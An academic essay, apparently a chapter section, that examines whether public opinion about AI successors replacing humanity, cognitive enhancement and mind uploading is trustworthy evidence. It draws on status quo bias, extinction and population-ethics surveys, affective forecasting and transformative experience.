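In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) uses Cohen's principle to argue that status quo bias can be rational. He uses the term more broadly than Bostrom and Ord do, for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, even if the preference has a deeper reason. For example, in the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job has good reason to wish he still had the first ones, however wonderful the new ones are.

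Nebel contrasts this with a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, with every sign reversed and every driver's memory adjusted. Many would see no reason to prefer the left just because people drive there now. Presumably that is because the switch would take away nothing anyone values, although someone fond of driving on the left might disagree.

An opponent of cognitive enhancement can now answer the reversal test by saying that either raising or lowering intelligence would damage something valuable that exists, such as our present way of life. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because the reason may be too weak to outweigh the benefits. The poisoned water example suggests that it is weak. When the poison disappears, rising intelligence would disrupt people's way of life just as the therapy would have, yet hardly anyone would think that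 a good reason to poison them again.

Nebel's argument is also a problem for anyone who thinks that idealised preferences determine what is good. Full information may not remove status quo bias, since the bias appeared in experiments where people knew as much about the alternatives as about the status quo. A preference theorist could stipulate that an idealised person doesn't know which option is the status quo. But this would assume that an option's being the status quo is irrelevant, which is the point in dispute.

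*Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen's principle turns a known error, the bias toward the status quo, into a theory. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that we can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. Pugh and colleagues support this with a case in which Michelangelo has just finished a statue of Eve when he thinks of a better use for the stone. We would mind the destruction of this statue much less than the loss of the David, though both exist. If history is what matters, humanity still has a strong claim to be preserved, because it has a long history.

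Cohen allowed that a large enough gain can outweigh the reason to keep something, and he thought that justice always does. Pugh and colleagues add that some enhancements preserve what we value, such as drugs that keep an old man's memory from fading. They also point out that future humans do not exist yet, so Cohen's principle does not cover them. If humanity dwindled peacefully, everyone alive would keep their life. To object, a follower of Cohen would have to treat humanity itself as an existing thing that outlasts its members. Cohen thought this way about All Souls, his Oxford college, which he considered worth keeping even though all its original fellows had been replaced.

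Cohen's principle, like loyalty to humanity, gives people a reason to refuse AI successors without showing that the successors' civilisation would be bad. But on Nebel's view, acting on that reason makes the outcome better in one respect.

### Why replacement has no reverse

The reversal test applies to a quantity that we can raise or lower, and replacing humanity is not a change of that kind. We could use the share of people who are artificial as a scale, but that share is now zero and cannot fall, so an opponent who thinks zero is best isn't relying on a coincidence. The best share of sewage in drinking water is also zero, and nobody considers that view biased. We could instead use the average happiness of whoever is alive, but most opponents would agree that more happiness is better; they object to who would have it.

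Bostrom and Ord limit the reversal test to changes along a continuous scale. They consider it less decisive for very large changes, because a large change may well overshoot the best point on the scale, while a small one is unlikely to. The test could therefore challenge someone's opposition to a modest memory implant without challenging her opposition to replacement by AI.

The double reversal test does not transfer well either. Suppose a disease makes everyone infertile, and the last humans build happy digital minds to carry on after them. Centuries later, the digital minds find a store of healthy human embryos. We might well think that the digital minds should not die out so that humans can replace them, but it does not follow that humans should have made way for digital minds if there had been no disease. In the water case, the same people live through both decisions. Here, the digital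 minds exist only at the second decision, so they have a claim to stay that they did not have at the first.

### A digital civilisation asked to make way

Suppose biological humans died out peacefully long ago, and ten billion digital minds have lived happily on Earth for thousands of years, with their own music, friendships and quarrels. Nearly all of them reject a proposal to stop making new minds, grow old together and leave the planet to a new population of biological humans, who would be just as happy.

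If digital minds refused to make way for humans, most of us would probably not call it a bias. They would be keeping their own traditions and the company of minds like their own, and they could appeal to Cohen's principle as well as we can. But humans who refused to make way for digital minds would have the same reasons. Both civilisations could be right that they had a reason to keep what they had, though they could not both be right that theirs was the better one.

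A survey could use this symmetry by describing both civilisations as equally happy, as Rowland did with Boris's two lives, and asking different groups of people which future would be best in different situations. In two versions, one civilisation exists and the other might replace it. In the other two, neither exists, and an automatic system will settle an empty, distant planet with either humans or digital minds unless someone changes the setting, which they can do without money or effort.

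| What drives the answer | Humans exist | Digital minds exist | Empty planet, set to humans | Empty planet, set to digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for humans | Humans | Humans | Humans | Humans |
| Keeping valuable things that exist | Humans | Digital minds | Either | Either |
| Status quo bias | Humans | Digital minds | Humans | Digital minds |

The empty planet case separates status quo bias from Cohen's kind of attachment, because nothing exists there to be attached to. Suppose 80% of people choose humans when humans exist, and 40% do when digital minds exist. The status quo then changes the answers of 40% of people. Now suppose that on the empty planet, 65% choose humans if the system is set to humans, and 55% if it is set to digital minds. The setting changes the answers of only 10%. If people are as biased towards a setting as towards an existing civilisation, 10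 of the 40 points come from bias and the other 30 from attachment to what exists.

The 40% who choose humans even when digital minds exist might think that human lives are better, or they might be loyal to their own kind, as Bernard Williams was. Researchers could test this by also asking respondents whether the digital minds would be wrong to refuse to make way for humans. People who think human lives are better have more reason to say yes than people who are merely loyal, who can accept that digital minds have loyalties too.

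## Whether the answers survive rewording and reflection

Even people with no status quo bias may change their answers when a pollster changes a few words or gives them longer to think. An opinion that reverses whenever the wording changes is poor evidence, but one that changes only in strength may still be informative. Researchers have hardly tested opinions about AI successors in this way, but they have tested opinions about human extinction, the size of future populations and mind uploading, which are similar enough to be useful.

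### How bad extinction seems

Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranks these in that order, from best to worst. Parfit then asked which step does more harm, the one from peace to 99% dead or the one from 99% to 100%. Judged by deaths alone, the first step is 99 times as bad. Parfit thought the second was the greater loss because only that step ends the human future, but he expected most people to disagree.

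Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested that prediction in studies with about 2,500 people. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and had it kill 80% instead of 99% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Respondents who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Anyone who chose the second counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Each respondent saw one of five versions.

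| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die, not people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile, and nobody dies | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but humanity has a very long and happy future unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues think that people think first about the victims. Sterility kills nobody, and respondents probably feel less for zebras than for people, so in those cases they had more attention left for the consequences. Respondents could have worked out for themselves that extinction leaves humanity without a future, yet reminding them of it doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Many of them had apparently not been thinking about the future before the reminder.

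The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The sterility version contained no such hint and still doubled the share in Britain, but its effect in the American sample was small enough to be chance. Leaving out people who gave an unexpected ranking doesn't explain the results, because the share still rises from 19% in the plainest version to 67% in the happiest when we count every British respondent.

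Some shifts of this kind are reasonable. Losing a happier future is worse, so people should respond to that difference, whereas an ideal respondent would have ignored the reminder because it didn't change the future. The happy version raised the share by a further 26 points in Britain and 27 in the United States, compared with the reminder alone. This suggests that people's judgments about extinction depend on how good the lost future would be, at least when someone describes it to them.

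Schubert and colleagues also found that people were more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad if they scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures reflectiveness using puzzles with tempting wrong answers. They also questioned 71 people who regarded reducing the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes as the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad even in the plainest version. These people had presumably already thought about the long-term future, but they would have been unlikely to choose the cause unless they had concluded that extinction was uniquely bad.

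None of the five versions included non-human successors, so the results don't show whether reflection strengthens opposition to replacement. The happy future was always a human one, and extinction left nothing in its place. Someone who chose the step to 100% might have cared about humanity, or about happy lives whoever has them. A sixth version could separate these two motives by adding that, if humans die out, happy artificial minds will carry on for just as long. If the share in Britain stayed near 77%, the successors' happiness would have counted for little with respondents, whereas a large fall would mean that respondents saw the successors as at least a partial replacement for what was lost.

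A recent follow-up leaves that question open, but it gives some idea of people's reasons. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 66% to 70% of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction in the next century would be bad, while fewer than one in ten thought it would be good. The reasons participants rated most highly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. AI successors could preserve much of that progress. A peaceful handover would avoid the pain, but participants tended to think extinction would be bad even without suffering.

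### Agreeing with both sides

In one of the American samples, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When Coleman and colleagues asked the other American sample to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. The statement about extinction didn't mention any other issues, and it is easy to agree that something important should come first when there is nothing to compare it with.

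Some people also agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. The usual check is to ask about the opposite statement too. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported regulation that slows AI down, and 37% agreed with opposing it. Let *s* be the percentage who agree only with the supporting statement, *o* the percentage who agree only with the opposing one, and *b* the percentage who agree with both:

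s + b = 71

o + b = 37

s − o = 34

The overlap *b* must be at least 8, because the groups cannot add up to more than 100%. If it is exactly 8, then 63% really support slowing AI down and 29% really oppose it. If it is 20, the figures are 51% and 17%, and the remaining 12% agree with neither. The gap is 34 points in both cases. Acquiescence can therefore inflate a majority without creating it, but we only know this because the researchers asked both questions. When a poll measures agreement with a ban but not with its opposite, we can't tell whether acquiescence created the majority.

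Researchers who study attitudes to future generations have had the same problem. Rethink Priorities' *Longtermism summary* describes a questionnaire with the statement that the living deserve more of our care than people who may be born later. Few people would openly deny that future people matter equally, but many will accept a statement that puts the living first. According to *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, 47% to 61% of respondents attached more importance to helping people now than to treating future people as equals, while 18% to 34% did the reverse.

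A question with numbers in it gives a result that seems different from the earlier one but is compatible with it. SoGive's *How do you value lives in the far future versus lives today* (2019) asked people to choose between saving one life today and 1,000 lives in 500 years, and only 18% chose the single life. Anyone who values a future life at more than a thousandth of a present one should save the 1,000. Someone who values it at a hundredth, for example, strongly favors the living but would still count those 1,000 lives as equal to ten lives today.

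Polls about digital minds could mislead us in the same way. If most people agreed that human interests should come before those of digital minds, we still wouldn't know how much more weight they give human interests, and the case for an enormous digital civilisation depends on that difference.

### Numbers too large to picture

Surveys are a poor way to measure how much people value something. The NOAA panel was troubled by a study that asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000 or 200,000 birds. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) note in *Population ethical intuitions* that a third group, asked about 20,000 birds, was willing to pay roughly the same as the other two. Respondents may have been pricing the thought of a dying bird, which changes little when the number of birds is a hundred times larger.

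Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how people judge populations of different sizes and levels of happiness. In one, participants compared two equally happy civilisations that both lasted millions of years, one with ten times as many people as the other. They answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers meant a preference for the larger civilisation.

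| Choice | Everyone is happy | Everyone is unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.7 | 2.3 |

People thought that more happy lives were better when populations were small, but slightly preferred the smaller civilisation when populations were in the billions. If they had simply been unable to picture such large numbers, their average rating should have been near the neutral point of 4, but it was lower. Several participants mentioned overcrowding, although the researchers had told them that there were several Earth-like planets and no problems of overpopulation. People asked about AI successors might have just as much trouble setting aside the idea of killer robots when told to.

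These answers bear on arguments like Shiller's, which count the number of successors in favour of replacement. The prospect of ten times as many happy digital minds would not have swayed the average participant. However, the separate group that judged unhappy civilisations cared more about avoiding misery as the numbers grew, so the answers don't show that people think numbers are irrelevant.

Other changes to the question altered how much weight people gave to misery. When participants in one experiment were asked what share of a world's inhabitants must be happy for the world to be better than nothing, they said about 75% on average, meaning it took three very happy people to make up for one very unhappy person. But when the question was about adding a single person, participants judged that a happy addition improved the world about as much as an unhappy one made it worse. A civilisation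 of digital minds in which 65% are very happy and 35% are very unhappy would fall short of the 75% threshold, but it would be well worth having if happiness and misery counted equally.

Participants thought it was good to add a happy person, even to an empty world. The public therefore seems to disagree with Narveson, who was neutral about making happy people. But the experiments were about people, and we cannot assume that participants would have said the same of happy machines.

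### Thinking harder

Two of the nine experiments also tested reflection. The researchers told some participants to follow their first gut reaction and others to think "long and hard". Both groups compared 1,000 people at the top of a happiness scale running from −100 to 100 with a larger but less happy population. On a scale where 4 meant equally good and higher numbers favoured the larger population, the averages were:

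| Larger population | Gut reaction | Careful thought |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

When participants thought carefully, both averages moved towards the population with more total happiness, but this changed which population they favoured overall only where they had been close to indifferent. They still leaned towards 1,000 blissful people over a billion half-happy ones.

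In the other experiment, participants compared 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90. Adding the second group raises the average from −100 to −95 but nearly doubles the total suffering. Participants leaned towards adding them, though slightly less after careful thought. But when asked in general terms whether it is good for unhappy people to come into existence if they are less unhappy than average, participants gave the opposite answer. Across the three choices of this kind, 35% of those asked about suffering gave a general answer that conflicted with their choices.

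Many participants may not have fully understood the task. In the experiment with the blissful 1,000, about a quarter of those recruited failed to say correctly what zero on the happiness scale meant, and most of them thought it meant extreme unhappiness. Caviola and colleagues excluded them, but found the same pattern when they were included. Few polls about superintelligence check whether respondents have understood the question.

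Caviola and colleagues warn against directly inferring what we ought to do from judgments like these, but they consider a few patterns fairly robust. People care about the total amount of happiness and suffering, and in most cases they think it is good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones.

The preferences people state after being told to think hard are also far from idealised, because the instruction gives them no new information. Coleman and colleagues instead gave one group a 10-to-15-minute lesson in multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, which is the usual argument for taking small risks of extinction seriously. Afterwards, the group's average was −0.69 on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise issues such as healthcare) to 3 (strongly prioritise preventing extinction), compared with −0.68 in a group that had no lesson. People had not ignored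 the lesson, since it lowered their median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%.

In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it should be society's top priority. Asking this first lowered the median threshold for prioritizing preventing human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. It hardly changed participants' actual priorities, which averaged 0.54 without the extra question and 0.64 with it.

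The averages for the untreated groups are more worrying than either result. Both groups were Americans recruited through Prolific, two months apart, and they answered on the same scale, but one leaned towards preventing extinction (0.54) and the other towards healthcare and similar issues (−0.68). The groups may have differed by chance, but the questions also differed slightly. The group that favoured preventing extinction had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened. If that was the cause, one introductory sentence had a larger effect than a quarter of an hour of teaching, and it changed the direction of the average answer as well as its strength.

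Several days of evidence and discussion might have more effect than a short lesson. The South African group that deliberated about heritable genome editing ended up strongly in favour of using it to prevent serious inherited conditions. A British citizens' jury heard evidence in 2022, and a majority voted for the government to consider allowing embryo editing for serious disease, though its members had an unusual stake in the question because they all had personal experience of genetic conditions. Majorities in many countries already held the same view in Pew's polls, so discussion did not overturn the usual answer. To measure how much discussion changes people's views, researchers need to question them before and after it, along with a similar group that never meets. Such studies would be particularly useful for AI successors, which few people have ever discussed.

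### Disgust and science fiction

Experiments on mind uploading bear more directly on succession. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues had 952 people in the United States and Finland read versions of a story for *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (2018). In the story, tiny machines replace a scientist's brain cells one by one and copy their workings to a computer. When the machines finish, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer.

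People condemned the scientist about equally when the details of the story changed. In one experiment he woke up in a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. In another his heart either stopped or kept beating, and the story either described how he felt afterwards or left this out. With only about 40 people for each destination, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. They also never varied the most important detail, which is whether the scientist woke up at all. A version in which the program behaved like him but felt nothing would have tested whether people's approval depends on anyone surviving.

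Differences between respondents mattered more. People who put a high value on purity, such as decency and chastity, were more likely to condemn the scientist, as were people easily disgusted by sexual matters. Science fiction fans were more likely to approve. Among 303 Finnish students, each extra point on a seven-point scale of interest in science fiction was associated with about 0.2 points more approval, also out of seven. Two students at opposite ends of the interest scale would differ by a little over one point.

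Nobody seems to know why sexual disgust should matter here. In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021), Laakasuo said the group had repeatedly found the link but still could not make sense of it. Few respondents were revolted by the story itself, and on average they rated the scientist's actions below 3 out of 7 for how disgusting or dirty they were.

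A person's reaction to overhearing her neighbours has no bearing on whether an uploaded mind would have a good life. To the extent that condemnation depends on this kind of sensitivity, it would occur just as often whether uploading was good or bad, so it isn't evidence either way. The same applies to approval that comes from years of reading about friendly androids. Science fiction fans may have thought more carefully about uploading, or they may just be used to it. The researchers measured people's interest in science fiction but did not assign it, so fans may also have taken it up because they already liked such ideas.

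Disgust may have less to do with opposition to enhancement. *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities* also found that people interested in science fiction were more willing to accept enhancement, but purity norms did not help predict acceptance once the researchers accounted for other traits. This makes it harder to dismiss opposition to brain chips as squeamishness, particularly as many of Pew's respondents gave reasons unrelated to purity, such as social pressure.

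Approval also varies with beliefs about an afterlife. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality* (2023) reports a survey of 1,007 people who read a similar story. On a seven-point scale of moral approval, people who believed there is no afterlife averaged 4.6, those who were unsure 4.2, and those who believed in one 3.9. People who felt their own lives mattered more in the grand scheme of things approved less, whatever they believed about an afterlife.

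The average for the whole sample was about 4.2, slightly on the approving side of neutral. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers. Some of the difference may come from the sample, since the participants came from Prolific, whose users seem to be less opposed to these technologies. But the questions also differed. In the story, a scientist chose to upload himself and it ended well for him, while the AIMS statement mentioned neither a volunteer nor a good outcome. People who dislike uploading in general may still think that this scientist did nothing wrong.

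### Direction and strength

A defender of public opinion can reply that these experiments mostly show how badly people judge amounts, and that people who misjudge amounts can still recognize large differences. All three groups in the bird study would pay to save birds, so they agree that saving birds is good, even if the sums they gave mean little. In Schubert and colleagues' British and American samples, the share who found extinction uniquely bad ranged from 19% to 77% across versions of the question, but in every version at least 78% ranked no catastrophe best and the 100% catastrophe worst.

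The reply is convincing when a question involves only a loss or only a gain, but a good replacement for humanity would involve both. Suppose a woman thinks that the end of humanity would be bad and that a civilisation of happy digital minds would be good. She might always put the loss at 10, but put the gain at 7 after reading one description and at 12 after reading another. She would then judge the replacement bad overall in the first case and good overall in the second, even though she still thinks the loss is bad and the gain is good. Unstable amounts are therefore a serious problem for the most important question about AI successors, which is whether replacing humanity with them would be good overall.

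Some findings hold up across different wordings. People have accepted biotechnology for treating serious disease far more readily than for making healthy people cleverer or better looking, in several countries, over several years and after deliberation. In two polls five years apart, most Americans said they would not want a brain chip to improve their own thinking. Support for banning superintelligence varies widely with the alternatives offered, but polls that let people choose the pace of AI development consistently find that most want it to slow down or wait for proof of safety. In every sample researchers have surveyed, most people think human extinction would be bad.

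Other findings are much less steady, including opinions about much longer lives, faster thinking and a ban on sentient AI. The majorities for banning AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids could also shrink a good deal if the AIMS statements gave the enhancement a purpose, since people's views of brain chips depend heavily on what the chips are for.

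## Whether people can foresee what they will value

People can oppose a technology no matter how a poll words the question, and still be glad of it ten years later. If this happens often, even consistent opposition is weak evidence that a technology would be bad. We can't observe how people would feel after AI replaced humanity, but we can check whether opposition to earlier medical technologies lasted.

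### In vitro fertilisation

In 1969 a majority of Americans told the Harris poll that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. Less than two weeks later, a Gallup poll found that 60% of Americans favoured the procedure and 27% opposed it. In the same poll, 53% said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child (reprinted in the US Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer*, 1979). By 2024, 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable and 10% morally wrong, Illinois Baptist reported. In Australia, support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*.

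The 1969 and 1978 polls asked different questions, so they are weak evidence that people dreaded IVF until they saw a healthy baby. Someone can think a procedure is against God's will and still want doctors to offer it. The Conversation argues that the hostile media coverage of the time never reflected public opinion. Gallup's wording probably also raised support, since it mentioned couples who could not otherwise have a child and gave only "not natural" as a reason to object.

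In a Harris poll of 1,501 American women, taken the same week as Gallup's, 85% thought IVF should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children. Only 21% would have offered it to unmarried couples, and 63% wanted to prohibit it until further tests had shown its effect on birth defects. Much of the caution was therefore about safety, as is much of the opposition to superhuman AI now. Experience could settle that doubt, and *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003) reports that there were more than a million IVF children by 2003.

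Experience with IVF could not settle every objection to it. The theologian Paul Ramsey told the Ethics Advisory Board that the United States should not allow IVF, "not now, not ever". He warned that the procedure might produce a damaged human being and called it an assault on marriage, in testimony that Americans United for Life republished in 2021. Healthy children born through IVF are evidence against the first objection but not the second. They also do not show that discarding embryos is acceptable, and only 49% of Americans thought it was in 2024.

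### The technologies people remember

Opposition does not always fade. About two-thirds of Australians disapproved of using IVF to choose a child's sex in both 2007 and 2016, and the share who strongly disapproved rose from 31% to 40%, according to *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia*.

The public was enthusiastic about organ transplants before the results justified it, though early supporters were right about what transplants would become. Surgeons performed the first human heart transplant in December 1967, and a Gallup poll a few weeks later found about 70% of Americans willing to donate their organs after death. Surgeons around the world transplanted about 100 hearts in 1968, but most patients died within months, and most hospitals soon stopped. The operation became routine only in the 1980s, when better drugs could prevent rejection. About 90% of American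 adults now support organ donation.

Early enthusiasm can also be badly wrong. In a 1937 poll for *Fortune* magazine, about two-thirds of Americans favoured compulsory sterilisation of people then called "mental defectives". American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws that hardly anyone now defends. The Catholic Church condemned eugenic sterilisation in 1930 and IVF in 1978. Most people today would agree with it about sterilisation but not about IVF, so its mistake about IVF did not make it a poor judge of everything new.

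People who expect opposition to AI successors to look foolish one day tend to cite technologies like IVF, which went ahead despite opposition. These are a biased sample of the technologies the public has opposed. Suppose the public opposes 20 new technologies, of which 15 are bad and 5 are good. Governments stop 12 of the bad ones, so 3 bad ones and all 5 good ones go ahead. Someone who looks only at those 8 will find that the public was wrong about 63% of them, although it was wrong about only 25% of all 20. If companies then withdraw the 3 bad ones and everyone forgets them, the public will seem to have been wrong every time.

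The record can also leave out good technologies that opposition stopped. In Yankelovich Partners' *America* (1998), 86% of Americans disapproved of cloning to let parents have a twin later. In another American poll, listed by the Center for Genetics and Society, 74% said human cloning was against God's will, an objection people once made to IVF. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, so we can't tell whether those respondents would have changed their minds.

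### Predicting feelings

People tend to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect their feelings, a tendency psychologists call the impact bias. In studies from the late 1990s, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked students in relationships how happy they would be some time after a break-up, and asked other students who had been through one how happy they were. The first group expected to be much less happy than the second group was.

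*Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* gives two main reasons people mispredict their feelings. They concentrate on the event and forget what else will occupy them, and they underestimate how well they will adapt. Someone who imagines a world run by digital minds could easily do both. She might imagine the machines filling her day and forget that she would still be occupied with her friends, her garden and her health.

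The size of the bias depends partly on the question asked. A person predicting her feelings after a break-up is thinking about the break-up, but she may not be when asked months later how happy she is in general. *Using emotion to guide decisions* reports that people predict how intensely they will feel about an event more accurately than they predict how they will feel in general.

People also predict their feelings fairly well over short periods. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 adults in Australia predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100. Their predictions of negative feelings averaged 29.5, as did their ratings when they looked back on each day. But their predictions for the whole coming week averaged 39.7, while their ratings when they looked back on it averaged 31.6.

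If people expect an ordinary week to be worse than it turns out, they may also overestimate how much they would dislike living alongside AI successors. They may still be right that they would dislike it, since people can usually tell whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant, according to *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*. People can also mispredict their feelings without being wrong about what is valuable, just as a widow who recovers sooner than she expected was not wrong to want her husband to live.

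### Disability and the view from outside

Disabled people often rate their lives much higher than others expect. In interviews with 153 disabled Americans, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) found that 54% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) prompted 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people to record their moods several times a day for a week. The two groups had similar moods, although the healthy people had expected dialysis patients to be much unhappier. *Surprisingness and Occupational Engagement Influence Affective Forecasting in Career-Relevant Contexts* notes that healthy people make the same kind of mistake about HIV.

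Studies that follow the same people over time find less adaptation. Lucas (2007) used long-running German and British surveys and found that people who became disabled grew markedly less satisfied with their lives, on average, and recovered little of the loss. Because these surveys recorded satisfaction before the disability began, they measure the change better than a comparison between two groups does. But a person's idea of a good life may change when her health changes, and she may then give the same satisfaction rating to a life she would once have rated lower.

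People can also be content with a condition and still want to be rid of it. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that patients with colostomies report being about as happy as other people, yet many would give up part of their remaining lives to be without one. Researchers who asked only about happiness would miss this preference.

Outsiders probably exaggerate how bad a disabled life is, but this does not show that insiders' ratings are exactly right. Anyone judging the life of a digital mind has less evidence than the healthy people in these studies. Those people could have asked a patient who remembered being healthy, but no digital mind will remember being human unless uploading works.

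### The end-of-history illusion

People's values may change as well as their feelings. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports surveys of more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. Some described how they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how they would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported for the same decade of life. This held for personality, preferences such as favourite foods, and the importance people gave to ten basic values such as security and success.

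In a smaller study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that Quoidbach and colleagues had relied on memory instead of measuring change. They had partly checked this against a separate survey that tested 3,808 people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. Agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where 1 means no change. The recollections of Quoidbach's participants scored 0.51 on the same measure and their predictions 0.65, so the recollections were much closer to the change measured in the survey.

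Berreby reported a different objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. A woman might be sure that something about her will change without expecting any particular thing to change. If she predicts that she will keep her favourite food, favourite music and best friend, each prediction may be reasonable even if she expects to be wrong about one of them. That could explain the results on preferences, but not why people also predicted less change when Quoidbach and colleagues asked them directly how much they would change as a person.

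Later studies tracked the same people over time. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) followed 2,390 Americans for about nine years. It found that 36% had predicted too little change in their life satisfaction, 38% were accurate and 26% had predicted too much, and concluded that most people do not have the illusion. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) reanalysed the same survey and found that people underestimated change on average. The two results are compatible. In *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020), the average predicted change was 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average actual change was 0.97.

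*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) found that young adults mostly failed to foresee decline. Students whose personality scores rose over a year had predicted an average rise of 8 points out of 100, but gained 13. Those whose scores fell had predicted an average rise of 4 points, but lost 12. Some of the measured change is error, because even people who haven't changed answer a little differently the second time.

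People probably underestimate how much their values will change, but not by much. The studies do not show which way views about AI successors would move, though people seem to have the most trouble foreseeing changes for the worse. This error also matters more for enhancement than for replacement, because people who die out cannot revise their opinions as an enhanced person might.

### Transformative experience

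The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some changes are hard to judge in advance for a deeper reason than poor forecasting. An experience can teach you something you could learn only by having it, such as what a durian tastes like. It can also change what you care about. Having a first child often does both.

Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say life as a vampire is wonderful in ways a human can't understand. You can't imagine it well enough to judge for yourself. If you accept, you will probably agree with your friends, but partly because you will then have a vampire's values.

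Radical enhancement and uploading could be like this. Suppose a woman now rates an ordinary life at 6 and life as a digital mind at −4. If she uploaded, she would rate them at 2 and 9. Give her present ratings a weight of w and her later ones a weight of 1 − w:

advantage of uploading = w × (−4 − 6) + (1 − w) × (9 − 2) = 7 − 17w

Uploading is the better choice only if w is below about 0.41. Richard Pettigrew has defended weighing a person's present and future values in roughly this way, but the two selves are likely to disagree about the weight. Neither is neutral, because her present self knows less about digital life and her later self may have forgotten why human life mattered to her.

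Paul suggested that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. That desire may be a good reason to have a child or try a brain implant, but not to replace humanity, because the people who have it would not be there to find out.

Some philosophers reply that we can rely on testimony. We can learn that most people who have had an experience are glad they had it, even if we don't know what it is like. This works for many ordinary choices, but it assumes that people are glad because the experience was valuable, and not just because it would have made them glad whatever its value.

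### Approval that the change produces

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster used the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing as they adjust to what is available. He distinguished these from preferences people develop by learning about the alternatives.

Elster thought that reversing a change could help distinguish adaptation from learning. Suppose a man prefers the country while he lives there, the city after he moves, and the country again when he returns. He has probably just adapted each time. If he has lived in both and still prefers the city wherever he is, he has more likely learned something.

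A drug could produce approval even more directly. Suppose 98% of the people who take a pill will say it improved their life if it did, and 96% will say so if it ruined their life. An endorsement is then 0.98 / 0.96 = 1.02 times as likely if the pill is good, which raises the probability that it is good from 50% to 50.5%. A million endorsements would add little more if the only open question was whether the pill kept its takers happy by improving their lives or by altering their judgment.

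Complaints are more informative than approval. About 2% of people who take the pill complain if it is good and 4% if it is bad, so one complaint raises the probability that it is bad from 50% to 67%. The same reasoning applies to a society that has spent fifty years adjusting to rule by AI. An outsider would learn little from its general approval but could learn a good deal from a few well-informed dissenters.

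The same problem applies to people who oppose these changes in advance. They may prefer a world run by humans because they have known no other, and they can't claim that only later generations' values are shaped by circumstances.

### What AI persuasion can do so far

AI systems could also change people's values by arguing with them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for a children's charity. The paper attributes this advantage mainly to how much information the AI could supply and how quickly.

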